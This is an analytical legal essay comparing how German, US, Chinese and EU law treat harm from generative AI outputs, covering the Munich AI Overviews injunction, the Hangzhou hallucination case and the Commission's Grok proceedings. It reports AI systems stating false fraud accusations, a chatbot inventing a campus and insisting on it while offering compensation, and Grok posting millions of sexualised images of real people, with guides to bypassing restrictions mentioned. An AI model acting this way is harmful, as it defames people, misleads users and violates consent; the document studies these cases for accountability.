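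The burden of proof mattered just as much. The court treated the accusations against the publishers as untrue for the purposes of the case because they were seriously damaging and Google had not shown that they were probably true. It did not establish that the publishers always answered the telephone or unlocked every digital magazine. Some of the accusations may have come from real customer reviews, but unknown people had written those reviews, and rating sites do not verify them. The court also noted that Google had not shown that it or its AI had checked the accusations in any way.

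The claim about the debt collector failed because working with one is not damaging enough to shift the burden to Google. The last refusal is puzzling. The court said neither overview contained the statement, but the first one, as reproduced in the judgment, ends by warning of a known scheme that sells subscriptions and collects debts in a dubious way. The court may have read this as describing the scheme and not the publishers, but it did not explain.

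### An appeal and a disagreement in Berlin

The order is an interim injunction, a quick remedy that requires claimants to make their case credible but not to prove it fully. Google announced on 12 June that it would appeal. Foo (2026), in *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*, quotes the company as saying that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors", not the basic way AI Overviews display web content. No appeal court appears to have ruled yet.

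A Frankfurt court had considered AI Overviews in September 2025, when plastic surgeons objected to a summary about penis enlargement. According to heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI*, the court thought false AI text could unlawfully impede competition, which would let companies use antitrust law against Google. Overviews can reduce visits to other websites, and Google dominates search. But the surgeons lost because the summary, read as a whole, was "ultimately not false", as PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons' AI Overview lawsuit* reports.

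Vetrugno adds two more decisions, one from Hamburg about a chatbot's fabrication and one from Hamm under unfair competition law, and concludes that German courts are converging on liability. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, so that court may rule on related questions first.

A Berlin decision makes the convergence less certain. On 1 June, four days after the Munich judgment, LG Berlin II (2026) rejected a perfume distributor's claim over AI texts that named cheaper imitations of its brands. The court held that a reasonably attentive user would see the texts as a new format for search results, and that Google had no decisive influence on their content, which depended on what other websites had published.

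The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* describes the Berlin ruling as the opposite of Munich's. The law firm SKW Schwarz disagrees in its *KI Flash* (2026), arguing that both courts asked whether the text looked like search results or like an independent statement. The Berlin texts largely matched the underlying results, while the Munich overviews added accusations of their own. The legal tests also differed, because a trade mark claim requires Google to use the brand in its own commercial communication.

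These differences can explain the two outcomes, but the courts still disagree about control. The Munich court held Google responsible partly because it influences its algorithms, while the Berlin court considered third parties to be in control of the content in the same kind of system. The disagreement will matter most when an overview accurately repeats a false accusation from someone else's website. The Berlin reasoning would favour Google in that case, but the Munich court's treatment of the customer reviews suggests that Google could lose if the overview states the accusation as fact.

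### What Google would have to do to comply

The disputed overviews no longer appeared by the time of the judgment. Google said that machine learning had revised the text and that the risk of repetition was gone. LG München I disagreed because Google had not signed an undertaking with a penalty, which is the usual way to remove the risk in German law. The court also found that, even on Google's account, nobody could rule out that its algorithms would display the accusations again.

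A newspaper can comply with such an order by deleting an article and telling its editors not to reprint it. Google generates new text for each search, so it has to control answers it has not yet produced. Google could have avoided the injunction by signing the undertaking, but it would then have owed a penalty if the accusations reappeared. The order also applies outside Germany, because the court refused Google's request to limit it to German territory.

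The most direct solution is an output filter that blocks any overview connecting these publishers with scams or with the two companies. The filter would need more than a list of banned phrases, because the same accusation could appear in different words. Google could also switch off overviews for searches that combine the publishers' names with words such as "scam" and show only links. This would be safer but could also block accurate summaries, including the later one with a warning not to confuse the shop with another business.

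To prevent new cases, Google could use software to check every damaging claim against its cited source before display. This would probably have caught the worst errors in the Munich case, because the law firm's article did not mention the publishers. It would not have caught complaints that appeared in real reviews, so the system would also have to treat reviews as weak evidence. It could omit the accusation or attribute it clearly, for instance by writing that some customers complain of late deliveries. Attribution might not always protect Google, but it would avoid presenting a stranger's complaint as an established fact.

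Grünecker recommends tracing outputs to their sources, investigating substantiated complaints and correcting or suppressing errors. These precautions are sensible but do not guarantee compliance with an order that concerns the output itself. They could still matter if the accusations reappeared, because German courts fine a defendant for breaching an injunction only if it was at fault. Records of the filter, its tests and any earlier failures would help show whether Google had done enough.

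### Walters and Starbuck under different rules

Almost every point that helped the publishers in Munich went against the plaintiff in *Walters*, the Georgia case about an invented embezzlement accusation. OpenAI won because it had displayed warnings and Walters could show neither damage nor fault. The Munich overview had no such warning in its text, and the publishers needed to show only that the accusations could seriously harm their reputation.

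Much of this contrast arises because Walters sought money for a past statement, while the publishers sought an order against future ones. The Munich judgment does not require Google to compensate anyone. To win damages for injury to their reputation under the same part of the German Civil Code, the publishers would have to prove intent or negligence, which would make evidence about Google's testing and complaint handling important. The ruling is therefore less strict than the phrase "liable for AI answers" suggests.

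The distinction would also matter to the dentist in the earlier example. In Munich she could ask for an order to stop the provider from repeating the invented fraud conviction, without showing that it had tested its chatbot badly. She might also have a data protection claim, which the publishers lacked because EU data protection law protects only natural persons. But she would still need evidence of fault to recover the income she lost when patients went elsewhere. A private chatbot reply may also be harder to prove than an overview that appears for a predictable search.

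*Starbuck v. Google* is closer to the Munich case on the facts, because the claimants in both say that Google left accusations in circulation after they had complained. But Starbuck needs his complaint to help prove actual malice, while the publishers needed theirs at most to trigger a duty to check. The July 2026 ruling let Starbuck's claim proceed without deciding whether Google was liable. He may succeed where Walters failed if he can prove what Google's staff did with the letters.

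### Testing the ruling against a duty of care

Feng proposes that providers of generative AI should be liable only when they breach a duty of care, as intermediaries are. Courts would ask what the provider could reasonably have done to prevent the harm or end it after someone complained. In a case about a false chatbot answer, a court in Hangzhou, China, reached the opposite result from the Munich court.

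Under Feng's rule, Google might owe nothing for the January overviews, because nobody had complained yet. The publishers could still argue that reasonable care required Google to compare accusations of fraud with their sources before displaying them. They would have a stronger case about 10 February, when Google had known of the problem for eight days and the accusations were still there. Eight days may not be long for a difficult investigation, but Google could have checked this part of the complaint just by opening the cited article, which was about somebody else.

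The result would depend on what the duty required Google to do after notice. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, as the 2018 search ruling provides, it could argue that an outsider could not tell whether the companies were connected. If it had to compare the overview with its sources, it would probably lose. Feng's approach could therefore lead to the same result as the Munich ruling in this case, provided that courts did not extend search engines' full protection to AI Overviews.

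The two approaches would differ if Google had removed the overviews within hours. Google would probably have met its duty of care, but the publishers would still have faced a risk that the accusations would return. An injunction that requires no proof of fault is useful then, because it protects the victim without making the provider pay damages. Google would still bear the burden of preventing a repeat, including some wrongly blocked answers, but it is much better placed to do so than the publishers.

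For damages, Feng's proposal is more persuasive. A provider that checks sources and corrects errors promptly should be treated more leniently than one that ignores complaints, and strict liability for every false sentence would treat them the same. The comparison with intermediaries is less convincing. A search engine has limited duties partly because someone else wrote the page and can be sued over it. No third party wrote the accusation that the publishers belonged to a network of dubious companies, so AI providers should have a stricter duty of care than search engines.

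## China's content rules and the Hangzhou hallucination judgment

In December 2025 the Hangzhou Internet Court, which hears online disputes in eastern China, dismissed a lawsuit over a chatbot's false answer. The provider's care was central to the case, whereas the Munich court had not needed to decide whether Google was careless. The company won partly by showing how it had built and presented its service. Some of its evidence came from complying with government rules that have applied to Chinese chatbots since 2023.

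### What the Interim Measures require

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They do not apply to companies and universities that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public.

Article 9 gives providers the responsibility of "producers of online information content", so they cannot treat a chatbot's reply as third-party content. Earlier Chinese internet rules hold companies directly responsible for content they make, but generally hold services that carry content responsible only if they knew or should have known about a violation.

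Article 4 prohibits several kinds of output, including incitement to subvert the state, harm to the nation's image, ethnic hatred, obscenity, "fake and harmful information" and violations of a person's reputation or privacy. To improve accuracy, it requires only "effective measures". A chatbot that invented a fraud conviction for the dentist in the earlier example would violate the protection of reputation, but inventing her opening hours would at most suggest that the provider's measures were ineffective.

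Articles 7 and 8 regulate development. Providers must use lawful sources of training data, respect intellectual property, have consent or another legal ground for using personal information, and take measures to make the data more accurate and diverse. If people label data for the model, the provider must train them, give them clear rules and check samples of their work.

Article 14 connects outputs to development by requiring a provider that discovers illegal content to promptly stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the problem through measures such as further training, and report it to the authorities. A draft from April 2023 set a three-month deadline for retraining, but the final text has none. It is unclear when a filter is enough. In *生成式人工智能平台的著作权侵权责任*, 熊 argues that a provider may have to change the model itself when a particular prompt reliably reproduces content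 that infringes copyright. That threshold sensibly leaves single random errors to filters.

Under Article 17, services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities before launch. The draft would have required an assessment of every public generative AI service, according to the Library of Congress (2023).

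Article 19 lets regulators demand that a provider explain its training data and algorithms. Under Article 21, they can impose the penalties in existing laws or, where those laws set no penalty, issue warnings and correction orders and suspend services in serious cases. The dentist could complain through the channel that Article 15 requires, but the Measures do not provide for compensation. She would have to sue for that under China's Civil Code.

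### How output rules become a test before launch

*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, turns the content rules into numerical requirements. It grew out of a technical document from February 2024 and took effect on 1 November 2025. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek, whose own services are subject to the standard, helped to draft it. The standard is formally a recommendation, but it supports the filing process, so a company that wants to launch a chatbot has good reason to follow it. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published the English translation, considers it unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter parts in such a competitive industry.

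It lists 31 risks in five groups: violations of "socialist core values", discrimination, commercial violations such as copyright infringement, violations of other people's rights, and failures in sensitive services such as medical information. Before collecting data from a source, the provider must check a random sample. If more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", the provider may not collect data from that source. After collection, the provider samples the data again, applying the same limit, and then filters everything it will use for training.

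The standard's assessment methods set these minimum samples and pass marks.

| Test | Minimum sample | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Filtered training data, checked by software | 10% of the data of each type | 98% acceptable |
| Replies to risky questions | 1,000 questions checked by people and 1,000 by software, from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90% acceptable in each check |
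| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | No more than 5% refused |

The 90% requirement applies to the model's output before any other software has processed it, so a provider cannot pass by putting a strict filter on a badly trained model. It also cannot pass by training the model to refuse everything, because the last test includes harmless questions about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, and about gender and health. Providers must update the question banks at least once a month and have a procedure for repeating the safety assessment after important changes to the model.

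Because the pass mark covers all risks together, a model can pass while failing completely on one of them. Suppose a provider builds the smallest permitted bank, with 2,000 questions. Only 20 of them have to concern defamation, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about ten. A model that defamed somebody in all ten replies would lose one percentage point. The group on other people's rights contains seven risks with at least 20 questions each, and a model could fail all of these questions and still score about 93% if it made no other mistakes. The test protects the state's priorities much better than it protects people from defamation and other violations of their rights. The eight risks under "socialist core values", which include political offences as well as violence and pornography, need at least 50 questions each, so a model that failed all of those would score no more than about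 80%.

It does even less to ensure ordinary factual accuracy, which has no pass mark. Assessors check only that the provider has technical measures to improve it. Gross inaccuracy counts as one of the 31 risks only in sensitive services, so a general chatbot that repeatedly invented college campuses would probably not be marked down for it.

The government has since added more rules. In *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, 解, 任 and 周 (2026) trace the system from rules on recommendation algorithms in 2022 to measures on human-like interactive services in 2026, and consider it largely formed. Those measures took effect in July, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm 植德律师事务所. The same issue reports that in the first phase of an enforcement campaign, regulators dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules and removed over 6 million illegal items. Providers can also face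 criminal charges, and the bulletin's January issue lists an appeal hearing in China's first case of a criminal sentence for an AI provider over pornographic content.

### The campus that did not exist

The Hangzhou case concerned a much less serious output. In March 2025 a man registered for a general-purpose chatbot, and on 29 June he asked it about applying to a college. The chatbot described a campus that did not exist. When he objected, it insisted the campus was real and offered him 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) if the information was wrong. It admitted the mistake only after he supplied admissions information from the college's website, and then advised him to sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court, according to 浙江法治报's *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), a newspaper report on the judgment. 浙江法治报 (2026) added in April that the college was a vocational institution in Yunnan. The man filed his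 lawsuit on 25 July 2025.

The plaintiff asked for 9,999 yuan. He said the false information had made him miss a chance to apply, and that he had spent money on checking it and pursuing his claim. He also relied on the chatbot's promise.

The court held that the promise did not bind the company. Under Chinese law, an AI system is not a person and cannot act as a company's agent or messenger. The company had not used the chatbot to communicate an offer of compensation or otherwise indicated that it would honour such statements, and the user could not reasonably rely on a randomly generated promise. This reasoning is convincing for an absurd offer made during an argument about a campus. It would be weaker if a shop used a chatbot to quote prices, because the shop would have chosen to make offers through it.

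### Why the court required fault

The user's other claim depended on whether the chatbot was a product. Chinese law makes producers strictly liable for defective products, while the general rule in Article 1165 of the Civil Code requires fault. The court classified the chatbot as a service, partly because the Interim Measures use that word, so it applied the general rule.

The judgment's first reason was that a general chatbot has no specific purpose and no practical quality standard for inspecting it. The national standard, which had taken effect a few weeks earlier, sets several pass marks but none for accuracy, so the argument holds in a case about an invented campus. The argument would be less convincing if a model repeatedly produced material that the standard tells assessors to count.

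The court also said that providers cannot sufficiently foresee or control what their systems generate. That is true of any particular reply, but a provider can measure how often its model invents facts about colleges, and it decides when the system must consult a reliable source. Similarly, manufacturers are liable for defects even though they rarely know which customer a defect will injure.

The other two reasons were that generated information is not usually dangerous enough to justify strict liability, and that strict liability could hold back the industry. The second is a policy choice. A judge from the court defended it in a comment published with the newspaper report, arguing that a fault rule lets courts raise the standard of care as technology improves, while strict liability at this stage could discourage innovation. The Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, took a similar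 view in its annual report in March 2026, saying that judges had correctly understood the "margin for error" in technological innovation (Dang, 2026, *China's top court says it treats AI cases with care*).

The user claimed only lost money and opportunities, which lawyers call pure economic loss, and not an injury to his body, property or reputation. The court therefore asked whether the company had breached a duty of care, and refused to infer unlawful conduct from the loss itself.

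### The three duties and the company's evidence

The strictest of the three duties the court described requires providers to closely review toxic, harmful or illegal content. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, interprets this as a duty to achieve a result, so the provider is at fault if its system generates content that the law expressly prohibits. This is close to strict liability, which the court had just rejected for chatbots in general.

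Providers must also tell users, in a notice that is easy to see, that AI generated the content and that it may be wrong. For questions that affect personal safety or property, they must give a direct warning at the right moment. The company had put notices on its welcome page, in the user agreement and in prominent places on the screen.

The remaining duty is to use industry-standard measures to make answers more reliable. The court did not require answers to be correct. It relied on the Interim Measures, which call for steps to improve accuracy, and considered it technically unrealistic to check every reply to every possible question. Providers in specialised fields such as healthcare, counselling and emotional companionship must meet higher technical requirements.

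The accounts of the company's evidence differ. The newspaper report mentions the notices and retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up documents and uses them to write its answer. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), by lawyers from King & Wood Mallesons, adds that the company had completed the required state filing and assessment and had several layers of safeguards. The court had not published the full judgment when the lawyers wrote in February 2026, so it is hard to tell how much weight the court gave the filing.

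Neither account mentions evidence about whether the system searched for documents when it answered this question. Such evidence would have been useful, because the college's website had the correct information and the chatbot accepted it as soon as the user supplied it. A provider may have a good retrieval system that failed to run, or that ran and found the wrong page. If courts check only whether a provider has such a system, they reward it for adopting the right technology and learn little about how well it works.

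The user would have lost even if the company had been careless. He offered no evidence that he had missed an application or spent extra money, and the court found that the false information had not materially affected his decisions. Neither side appealed. As in *Walters*, the plaintiff proved neither fault nor harm, so the judgment gives little guidance on whether a careful provider would be liable for a mistake that does serious damage.

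### Cases that providers lost

Chinese courts had already applied a duty of care to AI providers in two cases about Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court ruled on a website whose image generator drew pictures that closely resembled the character. *The world's first case involving a generative artificial intelligence*, by Jiang and Wu, describes this as the first ruling anywhere on whether a generative AI provider was liable for copyright infringement in its output. The court found that the company had no complaint channel, did not warn users about infringement and did not label its images as AI-generated. It ordered the company to pay 10,000 yuan.

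These failings were easy to prove but had little to do with why the model produced the pictures. It could have drawn the same Ultraman even if the company had provided labels and a complaint button. A filter for the character's name would have been more relevant, and the court did require the company to prevent further infringing images.

In the Hangzhou case later that year, users uploaded pictures of Ultraman to a platform and trained small models that could reproduce the character. The court held the platform liable for contributing to infringement. Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, concludes from these cases that courts expect more care from providers that control the process and profit from it. The platform offered the tools and could have checked what users were training, although it did not draw the pictures itself.

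Reasonable precautions can also protect such a platform. In November 2025 a Shanghai court held a user liable for infringing the copyright in Medusa, a character from a fantasy series, but cleared the platform. The platform had a complaint mechanism and copyright terms in its user agreement, and the court saw no evidence of fault, according to Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026* (2026). Courts have not used a consistent test. The *China GenAI Litigation Update* (2026) describes an approach in which the court considered the provider's involvement and its control over inputs and outputs before finding direct or indirect infringement.

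The fake-review case, which the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court made public in May 2026, concerned the purpose of a tool. Two companies offered software that wrote recommendation posts for a popular social media platform with one click. A user could enter a product's name and receive several hundred words about an experience nobody had had. The platform, whose rules require posts to describe real experiences, sued the companies for unfair competition.

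The court found that the companies had breached their duty of care in both how they operated the tool and what they intended it for, according to the Hangzhou government's *China's first AI-generated 'social recommendation post' case*. It awarded the platform 100,000 yuan and, as OECD's *China's First AI-Generated Fake Review Case Ruled* (2026) reports, ordered the companies to stop the service. More accurate software would not have helped them, since the tool did exactly what they advertised. The evidence about design and marketing strengthened the case against the providers, whereas similar evidence had protected a provider in the campus case.

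A case against Baidu would be more useful to the dentist. A court held the company liable for defamation after its AI answers falsely said that a lawyer had received a prison sentence, according to OECD's *Chinese Courts Rule Against AI Platforms for Defamation and Copyright Infringement* (2026). MLex's *Nanjing appeal court holds China AI provider liable for hallucinated defamation* (June 2026) described an appeal ruling, possibly in the same dispute, that held a provider responsible for false information about a person but did not adopt strict liability.

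The same technical failure can lead a chatbot to invent a prison sentence or a campus. Legally, the two differ because a false prison sentence damages a person's reputation, which the Civil Code protects directly. It is less clear which of the Hangzhou court's duties would apply. If an invented conviction is prohibited content, the provider would be at fault under Cheng's interpretation as soon as the chatbot produced it. If it is only inaccurate content, the provider might avoid fault by giving warnings and using a good retrieval system.

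### The top court's guidance

In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued 24 articles of guidance on AI disputes. They do not create new law, but Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that they have considerable practical authority over lower courts. Liability for harm involving AI now requires fault unless a law provides otherwise. Judges should consider how autonomous and transparent the system was, how dangerous it could be, what the provider did to prevent harm, and how far the provider could foresee and control the risk.

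A provider may have to pay for the harm if it is properly notified that its system is generating content that violates someone's personality rights, such as reputation or privacy, and fails to act promptly. Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026) reports that the guidance covers injunctions for AI content that threatens serious and irreversible harm, so the dentist could also ask for an urgent order. That would bring her closer to the position of the Munich publishers.

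Under the notice rule, a court could still find a provider at fault for ignoring its own test results, even if no one had complained to the provider. *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026), an account of the drafting in the court newspaper 人民法院报, reports the view of the top court's adjudication committee that judges should restrain companies' pursuit of profit and push them to take more responsibility for safety. It cites the campus case and a case in which a provider was liable for an invented crime.

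Proving that a provider was at fault before it received notice remains difficult. In copyright cases, the guidance lets courts require developers who deny infringement to produce evidence about their training data and how the model works. A similar rule for defamation would help the dentist. *The Study on Infringement Liability for AI-Generated Incorrect Personal Information* (Zhu, 2026) goes further and proposes presuming fault when the provider handles personal information, so the provider would have to show that it had been careful.

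Even then, her compensation could be small. 徐 (2025), in *论生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权损害赔偿*, argues that a false reply usually reaches few people, so damages should be modest, and that providers should not pay for downstream harm. 徐's proposed remedies include sending a correction to every user who saw the false reply. That would help the dentist more than an apology, because the provider may be the only party that knows who those users are. But excluding downstream harm could leave her uncompensated for losing patients, which may be most of her loss.

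### Whether a state filing proves care

A completed filing is relevant evidence if the required tests cover the type of error at issue in the lawsuit. If a chatbot produces a racist insult, for example, the provider could show that it had filtered the training data and that the model had passed its discrimination tests. A court would still need the results of those specific tests, but the records would help it decide whether the insult was a rare failure or a known problem.

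In the campus case the filing proved much less. It could show that the company had obeyed the law on launching its service, but hardly that it had taken reasonable care over facts about colleges. Even the current standard sets no minimum accuracy for a general chatbot, and the provider presumably filed under earlier requirements, because the service was already available in March 2025, before that standard took effect.

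A filing also doesn't distinguish careful providers from careless ones if every provider needs one to operate lawfully. A provider that checks answers about colleges against official websites and one that relies on whatever its model learned in training could both complete the same filing. If courts treat the filing as sufficient care, the second provider has little reason to pay for such checks.

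The case for using a missing filing against a provider is stronger. A company that skipped a mandatory assessment cannot easily claim to have followed normal industry practice, although the claimant should still have to show that the omission contributed to the harm. If the company did file, the court should ask for the test results on the relevant risk, the date of the test, any later changes to the model, and the company's response to known errors. The regulator may already have some of these records, but the Interim Measures require officials to keep companies' secrets confidential and give claimants no right to see the records.

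### What a real injury would change

If the user in Hangzhou had proved that the chatbot caused him to miss the application deadline, he would have overcome the court's objections on harm and causation. He would still have lost on fault, because the court found that the company had taken reasonable care, and a larger loss would not by itself change that finding.

More would change if a user were physically injured, for example by taking a dangerous dose of medicine on a chatbot's advice. The claim would then concern the right to life and health, so the limits on recovering pure economic loss would not apply. The court had already said that questions about personal safety need prominent warnings at the right time, and that providers of healthcare services must do more. A general notice on the welcome page would probably not be enough. Lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons consider it an open question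 what extra safeguards a provider owes to children, older people and users with mental health problems.

The classification as a service would also be harder to defend. Su, in *Determining liability in first AI chatbot lawsuit*, considers how Chinese law would treat the death of a teenager who had long conversations with a companion chatbot. Su argues that such a chatbot could be a product because a company develops it through a technical process and sells it, and because, unlike a general question-answering system, it has the specific function of forming an emotional relationship with the user. The definition in the Product Quality Law covers processed items made for sale and does not expressly require a physical object. Su adds that the Interim Measures, as administrative rules, should not determine civil liability just because they use the word "service".

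Under product liability, the family would not have to prove carelessness, and companies would have a reason to consider vulnerable users during design. The family would still have to show a defect and connect it to the death. The argument for product liability is strongest for chatbots with a narrow purpose, because a court can compare the design with that purpose. It is much weaker for a general chatbot that gives one wrong answer about a college. The top court has left room for this distinction. According to 最高人民法院's *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026), its guidance also covers how to define an AI product and how judges should identify a defect.

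Su accepts that courts are more likely to apply a duty of care, with higher requirements for intimate conversations. Under that approach, Su would treat safety features a company adds after a death as an admission that it had done too little before. This goes too far. New features can show that a precaution was possible, but a company may also add them because it learned something from the death. If every improvement counted as an admission, lawyers would advise companies to delay improvements until the lawsuit was over.

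### The scholars' draft AI law

China has no comprehensive AI law, although its main economic planning agency said in July 2026 that it wanted to speed up work on one. In March 2024, a group of legal scholars published a draft, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), that would answer some of the questions the Hangzhou judgment left open. Under Article 85, a provider would be liable for damage if it failed to meet its obligations under the law. For "critical AI", it would be liable unless it proved that it was not at fault.

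Critical AI would include systems that significantly affect a person's life, freedom or dignity. It would also include foundation models, the general models on which other services run, above a certain size and scale of use. The draft gives no figures, but a leading chatbot would probably qualify. Its provider would have to assess risks at least once a year and could use the records to defend itself. This would have made little difference in the campus case, because the company produced evidence and the user could not prove any loss. The dentist would benefit more, because she could prove the accusation and her lost patients, and the provider would have to explain why its precautions were reasonable.

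Other articles cover harm caused by users. If someone used a chatbot to write defamatory posts, the victim could notify the provider with initial evidence and proof of identity. A provider that failed to act in time would share liability with the user for the additional damage. This ordinary notice-and-takedown rule does not fit the dentist's case well, because the man who asked about her did nothing wrong. Article 88 would let a person injured by a defective AI product claim compensation from the producer or seller, so strict liability would remain available for some systems.

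The draft has a large gap for models that anyone can download. A company that provides a foundation model would share liability if it did nothing when it knew, or should have known, that another business was using the model illegally. Open-source models are exempt from that rule, and the draft excludes free and open-source AI altogether. The exemption would protect volunteers and researchers, but also large companies that publish powerful models for free.

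Under the draft, good records could help a company reduce its penalties but could also expose it to punitive damages. Article 93 would let authorities reduce or waive administrative and criminal penalties for a company that had an effective compliance system and cooperated, but it would not reduce what the company owed to victims. Article 89 would allow punitive damages in serious cases if a company knew of a major safety risk and failed to take the necessary measures, and the company's own test report could prove that it knew.

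## The EU's Digital Services Act applied to Grok and ChatGPT

The Digital Services Act, which Google tried to use in its defence in Munich, requires very large online services in the European Union to analyse what might go wrong. A service can break the law by failing to do so, even if nobody has sued it. Most of the Act concerns content moderation, but its strictest part regulates how the largest services assess and reduce risks. In 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, applied that part to OpenAI's ChatGPT and to Grok, the chatbot that answers requests on the social network X.

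### Reported items and systemic risks

The Act treats individual items of content much as a notice-and-takedown system does. Article 16 requires every hosting service, meaning one that stores material for its users, to give people an easy way to report illegal content. A report counts as notice if a careful provider could recognise the illegality from it without a detailed legal examination. The Act bars governments from making services monitor everything they carry.

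A second layer of duties applies only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU.

| Article | What the company must do | When |
|---|---|---|
| 34 | Analyse the systemic risks of its service and related systems | Every year, and before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks |
| 35 | Take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them | Continuously |
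| 37 | Pay for an independent audit | Every year |
| 42 | Send its risk and audit reports to regulators and publish them, without confidential details | After each audit |

Systemic risks include the spread of illegal content, gender-based violence, and harm to minors, elections, fundamental rights or people's health. To decide whether a company complied with Articles 34 and 35, the Commission has to find out what the company knew about the risk and what it did in response. One illegal image, or its removal within the hour, is not enough to decide this.

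Fines can reach 6% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover, but victims receive none of the money. Article 54 lets users of a service seek compensation for losses caused by a breach. That may not help someone like the dentist in the earlier example, who never used the chatbot that generated the accusation against her.

### How Grok came to post the images

Grok was developed by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owned X when the scandal began. X has used Grok since 2024 for tasks such as generating pictures and adding background information to posts, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026). Grok also has a public account on X. A user could reply to somebody's photo with an instruction to change it, and the account would post the result publicly.

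In late December 2025, users began asking Grok's account to undress people in real photos or put them in bikinis or sexual positions. Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Over the next nine days, the account posted more than 4.4 million images, about fourteen times as many as in the previous nine days, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

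In X's first response, a spokesperson warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face "the same consequences as if they upload illegal content", TechSpot reported. But the company's own software had made the pictures and published them from its own account, so X might have trouble claiming a host's protection from liability, as Google had in Munich.

Reports from victims could not have kept up either, because strangers could see each picture as soon as Grok posted it.

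### Estimating the number of sexualised images

The best-known estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026). The British non-profit took a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok posted on X over 11 days. Using AI, it classified 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised, and 101 as sexualised images of people who were probably children. It then multiplied these counts by about 231 to cover all the images, which gave estimates of 3,002,712 sexualised images and 23,338 sexualised images of probable children. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* repeats both figures.

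The sample is large enough to estimate the total. If the classifications were correct, the sampling error is only about 30,000 in either direction. The estimate for children is less precise because it is based on 101 images, and sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

The Center's definition of "sexualised" affects the 3 million figure more than sampling error does. The Center counted an image if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothes such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in a fluid meant to look sexual. A picture of an adult in a bikini therefore counted, even if that person had asked for it. The figure covers all the sexualised images Grok posted, so the number of illegal or non-consensual ones must be lower.

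Two other counts broadly agree. Conger and colleagues ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to find women and one to detect sexual content, and checked some results by hand. They conservatively estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million in nine days, contained sexualised images of women. Their total is lower partly because it leaves out men and covers fewer days. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) separately examined more than 20,000 images and found people in minimal clothing in 53% of them. In 2% of the images, a Google model classified someone as appearing to be 18 or younger, though that figure includes children who were fully dressed.

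The differences between these estimates hardly matter for a case about systemic risk. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Even the lowest estimate for Grok is far higher, although a video takes more work to make than a picture.

### X's restrictions and what remained possible

On 8 January X limited image generation through the Grok account to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* gives 14 January as the date when X stopped letting anyone use the account to make pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Grok then did not respond to most requests for bikinis but still produced pictures of people in leotards and one-piece bathing suits.

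These limits applied only to Grok's account on X. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's own app and website still let people generate sexual content in private. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June, WIRED reporters found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok.com, and that guides to getting around the restrictions were circulating openly. That is far fewer images than in January, but reporters can only find what is visible, so the count is a poor measure of how many such images people were making. SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million in documents for its stock market listing.

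Marsh argues in *Sexualized images on X* that the platform's problem with such images goes much further than Grok, and says that X blocked attempts by the research group AlgorithmWatch to study it.

X restricted the feature within two weeks, which suggests that it could have done so before launch. The later fix alone does not prove earlier carelessness, but the danger was already familiar. Undressing tools had existed for years, and xAI had given Grok a "Spicy Mode" for sexual content in August 2025.

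### Did X assess the risk before launch?

The European Commission opened formal proceedings against X on 26 January 2026. According to its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), it is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to its service, including illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to people's well-being. It is also examining whether X submitted a special risk report before launching functions with a critical impact. The alleged breaches concern Articles 34, 35 and 42, according to the fuller announcement reproduced by IT-Online. At the same time, the Commission extended a case from December 2023 to cover X's plan to let Grok help choose which posts people see.

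The missing report would be the easiest breach to prove, because the Commission can check whether it received one before the launch without deciding whether a particular picture was illegal. X could still argue that it owed no special report because one-click editing was a small addition to a tool it had offered since 2024. The Act requires a report only if a critical impact is likely, so the Commission cannot rely only on what happened afterwards. It would need to show that X should have expected such an impact, and the long history of undressing tools is good evidence for that.

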